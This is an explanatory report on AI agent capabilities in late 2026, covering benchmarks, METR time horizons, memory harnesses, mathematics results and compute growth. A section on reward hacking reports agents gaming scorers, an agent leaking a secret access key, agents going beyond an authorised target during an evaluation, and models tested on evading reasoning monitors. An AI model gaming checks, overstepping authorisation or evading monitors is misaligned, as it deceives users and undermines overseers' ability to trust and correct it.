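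The milestones have to be meaningful. When the researchers cut attempts at random points instead, success was 74.2 percent, hardly better than with plain GRPO. The final outcome also has to count. When it didn't, the agents learned to collect milestones in ways that led to failure later, and success fell to 23.4 percent.

The experiment shows that better credit assignment can remove most of the drop in performance on longer tasks in a small, orderly environment. But a "long" chore in ALFWorld is far shorter than an afternoon of office work, and office work rarely comes with a signal that a milestone has been reached. For professional tasks, people or models would have to write the milestones, and they could leave something out, as with any rubric.

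### Why coding came before computer use

Models became good at programming well before they could reliably operate an ordinary desktop, even though many desktop tasks have results that are easy to check, such as whether an order went through or a tax form reached the tax office. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, published in June 2026, Dwarkesh Patel argues that, as well as having a checkable result, a task must be "grindable" for RL to work, meaning that developers can run many attempts in parallel from an identical starting point. A thousand agents can each work on their own copy of a code repository, but they can't all practise the same purchase on Amazon, because Amazon would detect and block them. Developers can build imitations of such sites, but so far this has taken a lot of labour.

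Patel names two other causes. Pretraining includes much less good visual data than text, and video quickly uses up the space available for a task's history. He expects computer use to improve a great deal once models can themselves build accurate imitations of applications. He sees no similar way to train models to build a business or win court cases, where the result may take months and nobody can rerun the same events a thousand times with small changes.

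Scores from short desktop tasks suggest that computer use has largely caught up. Tasks in the original OSWorld benchmark take people about two minutes. According to the leaderboard site Steel.dev, people completed 72 percent of them, and the best early model completed 12 percent. In August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* put Claude Fable 5 at 86 percent on the current version. In a table in R&D World (2026), Claude Mythos 5 scores 85 percent on that version and 88 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. There is no obvious gap between those two scores, though percentages on different tests can't establish which skill is further along.

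Longer desktop tasks are much harder, and the choice of which score to quote matters a great deal. Epoch AI explains that full completion on OSWorld 2.0 means an agent passed every checkpoint in a task, while the partial score is the average fraction of checkpoints it passed.

| System | Completed in full | Partial score | Source of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | the benchmark's designers |
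| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5, lower entry | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5, higher entry | 44.3% | 77.7% | Snorkel AI |
| GPT-6 Astra | not reported | 72.6% | OpenAI, offline tasks only |

The middle three rows come from Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, which has two entries for Opus 5 at its highest effort setting, 13 points apart, with no explanation for the difference. Steel.dev warns that the June and August versions of the benchmark also differ in their tasks and grading. So the rise since Opus 4.8 is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The figure for Astra, from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, can be compared with the 70.2 percent that OpenAI reports for Opus 5 on the same offline tasks, but not with any full-completion score.

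A partial score of 78 percent also doesn't mean that an agent finishes 78 percent of its jobs. If an agent passed each of 27 checkpoints independently with that probability, it would finish about one job in a thousand. The real figure is far higher because failures cluster. Some jobs are entirely right and others are badly wrong, and the user still has to find out which are which.

Patel's argument fits part of this record. Progress came quickly on short tasks that developers can reset and repeat, and OSWorld 2.0 needed the kind of hand-built websites he describes. But developers don't publish enough about their training to show that imitation websites caused the improvement. Most of the remaining failures on long tasks also have little to do with screens. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 completed 20 to 24 percent of jobs that take a person under 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163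 minutes. Coding agents also fail when they lose track of a requirement. On SWE-bench CLI, which asks for changes across several files, the best model on Snorkel AI's site scores only 16.6 percent.

Long tasks are also expensive to repeat. Yuan's group estimated that Opus 4.8's best run cost about $72 per task, so 16 attempts at one task would cost about $1,160. A developer pays less to run its own model, but training can still be expensive even when the environment is easy to copy.

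### Memory during a task

A model can use only the text in its context window, the stretch of tokens it can process at once. A long task may produce more text than fits, including file contents, error messages and the model's own reasoning.

Developers can make the context window longer. OpenAI tests how well a model uses a long window by placing eight similar items in a long text and asking for a particular one. On texts of roughly half a million to a million tokens, Astra scored 96.3 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol 73.8 percent. An agent must also notice, without being prompted, that an email from three hours ago rules out what it is about to do. Patel quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that a model trained on short contexts may perform worse on long ones.

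When the window fills up, the simplest harness discards the oldest text. A better one has the model summarise its work and continue from the summary, a method developers call compaction. Summaries lose details, however. In the shop example, the summary might record the final repair but omit why the first one broke the annual report, and the agent could later repeat the mistake. For this reason, OpenAI added an experimental feature to Codex, its coding agent, that lets Astra keep notes from one window to the next and search earlier windows for anything the notes leave out.

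These methods help an agent remember things during a job. They don't change the model's parameters, so getting the agent to improve at the work over months is a separate problem.

### One model, two harnesses

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark shows how much memory can matter. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people.

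In July 2026, OpenAI looked into why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly at these games. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had only a record of past moves and a few brief notes when choosing the next one. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that when the company kept the reasoning and used compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced a sixth as many tokens.

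ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* then compared two harnesses on the organisation's semi-private games. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and requires the model to write down any information it will need later. The Provider Adapter uses the memory features that OpenAI built for Astra.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
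| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The well-known figures of 62.7 and 99.9 percent come from different effort settings, but at maximum effort the gap is still 36 points. The model was the same, so the harness accounts for the difference. Astra could evidently work out the games, but on the Standard harness it often failed to carry what it had learned from one move to the next. The adapter runs were also cheaper, at $18,817 for the best score compared with $26,098. This result supports the view that language models need only incremental additions, because changing the surrounding software removed what had looked like a serious weakness in learning from experience.

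The comparison can't show which memory feature caused the gain, because the adapter changes both at once. The bottom row is weak evidence that keeping private reasoning doesn't explain the whole gain. If Astra produced no private reasoning at that setting, the gain there must have come from how the adapter handled the rest of the history.

The headline of TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the harness's role. Sol had the same two features in OpenAI's July experiment and scored only 38.3 percent, so the model matters a great deal, even allowing for the different set of games. But TNW is right that the popular comparison of Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent is unfair, because Sol got 7.8 percent on the Standard harness. Strands Agents, which makes agent software, claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95 percent with the Strands harness and 30.16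 percent without it. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and a harness can include substantial help beyond memory.

ARC Prize doesn't call Astra an AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, whereas much of the difficulty in the expense claim came from information that changed or that nobody had stated.

### Satisfying the scorer without doing the job

An agent that can't repair the shop's report might write code that recognises the test's example and returns the expected total. The test passes and the attempt earns full reward, but the report is still wrong. Researchers call this reward hacking. It is the same problem as exploiting a flawed reward model, but an agent with tools has many more ways to earn reward without doing the task.

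In a harmless example from Yuan's group, the task is to find the shortest walking route through several places, but the scorer checks only that the route includes those places, so a driving route would earn credit. The group also looked for ways to gain credit through files, browser storage and other data not shown on the screen. When an agent edits an application's stored data directly, it isn't always clear whether it has found an efficient way to do the job or skipped the part that mattered.

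Harder tasks make the problem worse. If an honest solution succeeds in 50 percent of attempts and a trick succeeds in 3 percent, tricks make up about 6 percent of the rewarded attempts. If the task is so hard that the honest solution succeeds in only 1 percent of attempts, the share of tricks rises to 75 percent, and the model mostly learns the trick.

This limits how far people can trust an agent with long work. A person can look over ten minutes of delegated work, but after a week's work they will mostly see the finished product and a report that the tests pass. An agent that cheated successfully would produce the same things. A scorer can also miss damage. In one OSWorld 2.0 run, an agent uploaded a project as requested but published a secret access key along with it.

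Developers respond partly by building better scorers. For OSWorld 2.0, a coding agent wrote tests of each scorer, two people did each task from start to finish, and several strong agents then attempted the task so that the designers could look for loopholes. The designers also checked whether scorers rejected good work over trivial differences in format. These checks catch many flaws, but a more capable agent may find a loophole that the earlier ones missed.

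They also test how models behave when honest success is difficult or impossible. OpenAI built such a test after its agents attacked the company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 percent of the time, and Astra never did. On OpenAI's test of computer use, the rate of harmful behaviour fell from 22.0 percent for Sol to 2.4 percent for Astra. OpenAI designed and ran both tests itself, and Astra's zero on the first doesn't rule out other kinds of cheating.

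In its products, OpenAI also runs classifiers that read Astra's reasoning and actions and stop work that seems unauthorised. These classifiers depend on the reasoning being readable. OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's in tests where the model was told to evade monitoring, though Astra still seemed to struggle to hide the reasoning it needed for complex tasks. The classifiers also sometimes interrupt legitimate work. ChatGPT and Codex may then ask the user to review the action, but in programs that use Astra through OpenAI's API, the task stops, even if the agent has been working for hours.

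## What can these systems do at the end of 2026?

The most widely quoted measure of what agents can do is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human would take. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure in March 2025. People often misread the number, so it helps to know how METR calculates it.

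### How METR measures a time horizon

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR explains that it first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to do tasks as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. The tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that software can score.

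An agent then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T₅₀)^b)

Here p(t) is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, T₅₀ is the 50% horizon, and b determines how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon, where the curve crosses 80%, is T₈₀ = T₅₀ × 4^(−1/b). METR's staff also review suspicious attempts and rescore those in which the agent cheated.

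A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The even odds of success are an average, and the odds vary widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times start each task without background knowledge, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours' work by a new hire or a freelancer. An employee who already knows the project may need much less time.

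### From four minutes to sixteen hours

| Model | Date | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
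| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours | beyond the suite's range |

The first five rows are the values METR published in January 2026 with version 1.1 of its task suite. A correction in March lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20 percent, which doesn't change the overall trend. On the January figures, the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. These rates depend on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mostly because older models scored worse on the new mix and newer ones scored better.

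To find the 50 percent point, METR needs tasks that a model mostly completes and tasks that it mostly fails. By early 2026 it was running out of the second kind. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in the suite, leaving METR little with which to set an upper limit on its ability. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest. In May METR added Mythos Preview to the chart with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

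The suite had critics well before it ran out of hard tasks. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. For example, the agents never have to work with anyone else, and their mistakes are rarely penalized. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks in the original suite were in the range of lengths that mattered most for the best models at the time, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon a good deal. Most of those tasks were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning exercises, which AI companies train on for their own reasons.

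Witkin goes too far in concluding that the chart is almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of office workers. If METR's human times were all twice as long as they should be, correcting them would halve every horizon but leave the doubling time unchanged, so the trend is more reliable than any single value on it. The trend would be wrong if the errors grew with task length, which is a real possibility because METR has estimated most of the long times.

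METR's curve is based on the assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), a statistical re-analysis, estimates the relationship from the data instead. It finds that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, though the relationship is close to METR's assumption elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models made the first jump in 2023 and 2024 and the second in 2025, so the later progress was more impressive than the chart suggests.

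### What the 80 percent horizon adds

Few people would delegate a day's work on even odds. The simplest guess about how reliability depends on length is that an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. Its chance of success then decays like a radioactive sample:

p(t) = e^(−λt)

where λ is the failure rate. This gives a 50% horizon of 0.693/λ and an 80% horizon of 0.223/λ, so the second should be 0.32 times the first for any agent.

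Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's original suite, so under this model its 80% horizon should have been about 93 minutes. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, it was only 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09 to the 50% horizon. The ratio stayed low in later systems. On the newer suite, GPT-5.2 had a 50% horizon of 6 hours 34 minutes and an 80% horizon of 55 minutes, a ratio of 0.14. Opus 4.6 had horizons of about 12 hours and 70 minutes, a ratio of 0.10.

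An agent with these numbers fails more often on short tasks, and succeeds more often on long ones, than it would if its failure rate per minute were constant. For Opus 4.5, a constant rate would predict 94 percent success on a 27-minute task and 10 percent on a 16-hour task. The logistic curve through its two horizons gives 80 percent and 33 percent, so length evidently isn't the only thing that makes a task hard.

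One explanation is that tasks of every length include some that the agent can't do at all. Suppose this is true of 16 percent of tasks, and that the agent has a constant failure rate on the others. The ratio of the two horizons is then ln(0.84/0.80) / ln(0.84/0.50), which is 0.09, the same as for Opus 4.5. GPT-5's record of thirds also supports this explanation. If it is right, cutting a long job into short pieces will help less than one would hope, because the agent won't be able to do some of the pieces. Users would gain more from knowing in advance which pieces it can't do.

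The 80% horizon is also harder to measure than the 50% one. Fithian found a range of task lengths over which difficulty hardly changes, and Opus 4.5's 27 minutes is near the end of that range. If an agent does about equally well on 5-minute and 25-minute tasks, a slight change in its success rate can shift its 80% horizon by many minutes. A few broken tasks could have the same effect, which is one of METR's reasons for not publishing a 99% horizon. So the exact ratio is uncertain, but it is well below 0.32 for several models.

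### METR's update of November 2026

On 20 November METR replaced the exhausted task suite. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents results from public models on work that matters for AI research. The new suite includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the old one, along with more open-ended tasks.

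*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. This is about what we would expect from the old series. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February, and seven months of growth at that rate would bring it to 46 hours by September, when Astra came out. The two suites contain different tasks, so the agreement is only rough. If the 80% horizon is still about a tenth of the 50% horizon, Astra's 80% horizon would be around four hours.

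Models did much worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, METR's employees found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI benchmarks, welcomed these more creative tests of models and was not surprised by the results.

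These are only two tasks, and METR's researchers may be especially strict when judging work in their own speciality. The first result would be easier to interpret alongside the share of human designs that the same judges find useful. But it fits Dwarkesh Patel's point that RL needs tasks with results that developers can check, because developers may need months to find out whether an evaluation is any good.

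### The capability index and the exhausted benchmarks

A single test stops being informative once the best models score close to 100 percent. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* gets round this by combining many benchmarks into a single scale. The underlying idea comes from the statistics of school exams, where a pupil's ability and a question's difficulty go on the same scale:

score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

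C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The function σ is the same as in the reward model formula. A computer fits C_m, D_b and α_b for all models and benchmarks at once. GPT-4 and a model from 2026 may have hardly any tests in common, but they can still be placed on one scale if models released between them share tests with each.

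On this scale GPT-4 scores about 126, o1 scores 142, GPT-5 scores 150 and GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scores 167. Epoch AI puts the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year, and finds that the best score has risen much faster since the spring of 2024 than before. The units are arbitrary, but Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, mentions a rule of thumb that about five points correspond to a doubling of METR's 80% horizon. By that rule, 14 points a year means the horizon doubles about every four months, which is close to METR's own estimate. This agreement is only weak confirmation, because the rule comes from the same models and both measures rely mostly on tasks that software can score.

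Individual benchmarks have been lasting about a year. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems that Epoch AI released in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5 percent. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent in September 2026, and Epoch AI declared the test exhausted. Epoch AI had replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, but this can't explain a rise of that size. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster, from under 1 percent to 62.7 percent on its Standard harness in about six months.

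A benchmark can also become unreliable before models reach the top score. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped recommending SWE-bench Verified, a popular test in which models repair real software. It had examined 138 problems that models often got wrong and found that at least 59 percent had faulty tests, which rejected correct repairs. So when scores level off just below 100 percent, faulty tests may be the cause.

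Rankings of the leading models now depend on details such as how long each model may think. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that in November Claude Fable 5.2 led the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, with 65 points. But thezvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* notes that Fable earned that score at its most expensive setting, and that the leading models tie at 62 one setting lower.

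### Mathematics in the autumn of 2026

The most striking results of the year are in mathematics. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which many mathematicians consider the most important open problem in their subject, was reported in November. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. The location of these zeros determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. In *AI #196*, thezvi credits the proof to Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge, and reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the Lean version from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

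Nobody could referee a 17.4-million-line Lean proof by hand, but a small program called the kernel can check it mechanically. People then need to confirm that the theorem stated in Lean really is the Riemann hypothesis, that the proof adds no assumptions, and that the check succeeds on someone else's computer. The first is fairly easy because the hypothesis takes only a few lines to state. Mathematicians will still want to understand the argument, which may take much longer than checking it.

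thezvi treats the matter as settled, but his is a second-hand account of a result from the company that sells the model. Formal recognition will take years in any case. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof, requires publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians. Until outside specialists have confirmed the points above, the careful description is a reported proof with a version that a computer can check. That is much stronger than an ordinary announcement, and weaker than an established theorem.

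thezvi also reports that Anthropic has proved that VP is not equal to VNP. This is an algebraic relative of the famous P versus NP problem. Roughly speaking, it says that some polynomials that are easy to describe have no short recipe for calculating them from additions and multiplications. It doesn't settle P versus NP itself. Scott Aaronson, a leading expert on such questions, reacted to the autumn's results as a whole with capital letters and profanity.

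Models can do this mathematics without being able to reliably do half an hour of programming, because a mathematician using Lean doesn't need them to be reliable. A model can make hundreds of attempts at a theorem, and the computer discards the failures. Someone who delegates an ordinary job usually wants one attempt to succeed, and has to find the mistakes personally. The mathematics therefore shows how good a model's best attempts can be when checking takes almost no effort, but it is much weaker evidence about what happens when checking takes a lot of work.

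### Success on real work at OpenAI and Google

AI companies can see how agents do on work that their own staff need done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives estimates of how often agents completed research tasks without help:

| Human time the task would take | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The kind of task affects agents' success as much as its length does. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35 percent in launching them, and 25 percent in writing code for the systems that serve models to users. For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists success rates of 69 percent for communication, 58 percent for analysis, and 43 percent for building research infrastructure. Some work that looked finished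 contained mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues from such data that the famous charts badly mislead people. He looks for the 80% horizon, the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time. OpenAI has published success rates by task length for several months, and Google DeepMind published a similar chart for a single period when it announced Gemini 4 Argon. Naam gets a horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment because some tasks were ambiguous or impossible and some of the agents' tools broke.

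Naam compares these figures with the METR horizons predicted from the models' scores on capability indexes. The predicted horizons are roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times its figure, and six hours for Google, 41 times its figure. He also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the charts imply. He can't make the same comparison for Anthropic, which has released less detailed data and redacted most of the key evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

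OpenAI's two October success rates allow a rough check. If each range of task lengths is represented by its geometric midpoint, a logistic curve through the two rates has a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The match with Naam's adjusted figure is partly luck, because the curve involves no adjustment and extends well below the shortest tasks in the table. The ratio of the two horizons, 0.12, is more interesting because it is close to what METR found for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Real work has the same pattern of scattered failures on short tasks.

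The same calculation for March gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes. By this estimate, the 50% horizon at OpenAI doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. A curve based on two points is uncertain, but the result suggests that Naam is right about slow progress at high reliability, and that it would be wrong to conclude that real-world progress was slow in general.

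METR had already granted much of Naam's point about levels. It warns on its explanatory page that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI can do eight hours of an experienced employee's work, and that horizons probably vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Naam acknowledges that a specialist may be up to ten times as fast as the people METR times. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the code, this difference alone could reduce the gap from 33 times to about 3. Messier tasks and stricter grading could account for much of the rest, since METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

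Both companies' figures also depend on which tasks researchers choose to delegate. The success rate will understate the agents' improvement if researchers hand over harder work as the agents get better, and it will overstate what agents can do in general if researchers keep back tasks they expect an agent to fail. Neither company gave its agents a fixed set of tasks month after month, as METR does. The two kinds of evidence are most useful together, because METR's suite shows how quickly the models improve and the companies' data show how much of that improvement carries over to people's work.

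In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's everyday business. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two that lead its capability index. User reports on GPT-6.2 Astra, most of them negative, describe one way this can happen. According to thezvi's summary, the model solves extremely hard problems but often can't work out what the user wanted. These are opinions from people who chose to share them, but they match METR's finding about judgement.

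An agent that fails most of the time can still be worth using. Suppose a job would take a person time T, the agent succeeds with probability p, and checking its work takes time c. A person who delegates the job and redoes it after a failure spends c + (1 − p)T on average, which is less than T whenever c is less than pT. For a six-hour task with a 35 percent chance of success, delegation saves time if checking takes under about two hours. OpenAI's researchers clearly think delegation is worthwhile, since the median researcher's daily use of agents in October would have cost $2,400 at list prices.

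METR has also tried to compare people and agents by cost, using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that human contributors need about 16 hours of work for each 1 percent of extra speed, which METR prices at roughly $2,500. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. GPT-5.5 improved it by about 1 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5 percent, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise.

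METR used this to calculate an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value only below that budget. The estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300. Agents could find small improvements cheaply but did not keep finding them as the budget grew. The test dates from July, so it excludes GPT-6 Astra and its successors, and METR considers its estimate of human costs very uncertain.

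### Output in the wider economy

If agents were completing large amounts of work, this should eventually lead to more products that people use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) looked for this in software and found that AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent, with no corresponding increase in downloads.

The first two numbers would be consistent if writing code made up 36 percent of the work behind a release. If AI made that part 2.8 times as fast, the whole job would take 77 percent as long as before, and developers could release 30 percent more. The remaining work would include deciding what to build, reviewing the code and dealing with customers. Because these tasks would still take as long as before, even instant coding would raise releases by only 56 percent. An assistant that met the full definition would do much of this other work too.

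The missing downloads are harder to explain. Some of the extra software may be of little use, or people may have limited time for new programs. Download counts also leave out software that people write for themselves. thezvi mentions Eli Tyre, who built software over two months with a Claude subscription and about 70 hours at the screen. Claude Fable estimated that the same work would once have taken at least 7,000 hours and cost $500,000. A model's estimate of its own usefulness deserves some suspicion, and the cost of producing something isn't the same as its value. But projects like this would hardly show up in release statistics.

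Other uses are growing from a very small base. thezvi reports that purchases made by agents on people's behalf grew 80-fold in three months, but they are still too small to affect the overall economy. Businesses also need time to reorganise around any new tool, so weak economic effects in 2026 are only modest evidence about the models. They are better evidence against the idea that powerful assistants are already at work unnoticed.

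### How close this is to a powerful assistant

A powerful assistant is defined as a system that people can rely on to do work lasting days or longer, with the ability of a good professional, across most computer-based professions. The best models now meet the length requirement in one kind of work, software. They can finish tasks that would take a person a week, provided that the instructions are complete and a program can score the result. In mathematics, they appear to exceed the ability of good professionals.

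These systems aren't yet broad enough to qualify. The strongest evidence of their ability comes from programming, machine learning, cybersecurity and mathematics, where results are easiest to check. Most professional work also involves unstated wishes, other people and unwritten standards. METR's judgement tasks and Epoch AI's trial suggest that the models are still much worse than a good employee at such work, though both tests are small.

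The largest measured shortfall is in reliability. Even at OpenAI, where the users are experts and the work suits the models, agents fail at most tasks that take four to eight hours. If Naam's estimate of 16 minutes is about right, the 80% horizon on real work would have to grow 150-fold, or a little over seven doublings, to reach a 40-hour week. This is also the horizon that seems to have been growing slowly.

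## Can computation, data and money keep growing into the 2030s?

Even if the 80% horizon on real work doubled every four months, it would take about two and a half years to grow 150-fold. Developers have improved their models most dependably by using more computation, and each increase costs more than the last. The pace of progress into the 2030s therefore depends partly on the supply of chips, electricity, training text and loans.

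### How fast training runs have grown

Pretraining on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token. Making a prediction takes 2N operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, as Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) explains. Working back through the network to calculate the gradient takes about 4N more. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the total is about 3 × 10²³ operations. In RL, the model also has to generate each attempt, which adds at least 2N operations per token.

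The computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Chip performance per dollar has improved by only about 49 percent a year, so most of the growth has come from spending more. Dividing 5 by 1.49 implies that spending has grown about 3.4-fold a year, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 3.5-fold for training costs.

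Part of the growth in training computation has come from longer training runs. Epoch AI finds that training time has grown 1.4-fold a year and expects it to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027, because beyond that a developer does better to wait and start with newer chips and methods. Once runs stop getting longer, growth of fivefold a year would fall to about 3.6-fold.

### The pause around GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

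OpenAI used to increase its training computation about 100-fold with each numbered GPT. Another increase of that size after GPT-4 would have taken around 10²⁷ operations. An H100, Nvidia's standard AI chip at the time, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second and typically reaches 40 percent of that in training, so the run would have needed about 320,000 of them for three months. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had roughly 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. OpenAI also needed those GPUs to serve users and run experiments.

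Reasoning training had meanwhile made it possible to get much better models from smaller training runs. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives the example of a model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to train further. With the new methods, the same $2 million of further training could bring a model with $20 million of pretraining to the same level. OpenAI could have applied these methods to GPT-4.5, but that would have required slow, expensive experiments and more training tasks, and its rivals were ahead in coding. So it trained GPT-5 with what Epoch AI estimates was less computation than GPT-4.5, and still got a better model.

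This explanation could be true even if larger runs still worked. GPT-4.5's poor reception is some evidence that larger runs had become poor value, but it can't show whether a large model with the new training would also have disappointed.

Training runs grew again in 2026. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas, its largest run so far, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* identifies them as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips and mentions plans to bring 400,000 online. OpenAI hasn't published the total computation. If each chip did 10¹⁵ useful operations a second for three months, the total would be about 8 × 10²⁶ operations, but a longer run or lower-precision arithmetic could easily double that. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, for a time the largest known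 run, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

### Chips and memory

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after roughly sixfold growth in 2023. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant.

OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year over the same period. The company could grow faster than the industry because it started with a small share. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI computation at the end of 2025. If their computation quadruples each year while the world's triples, their share rises by a third each year and reaches about 80 percent within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as the chip supply.

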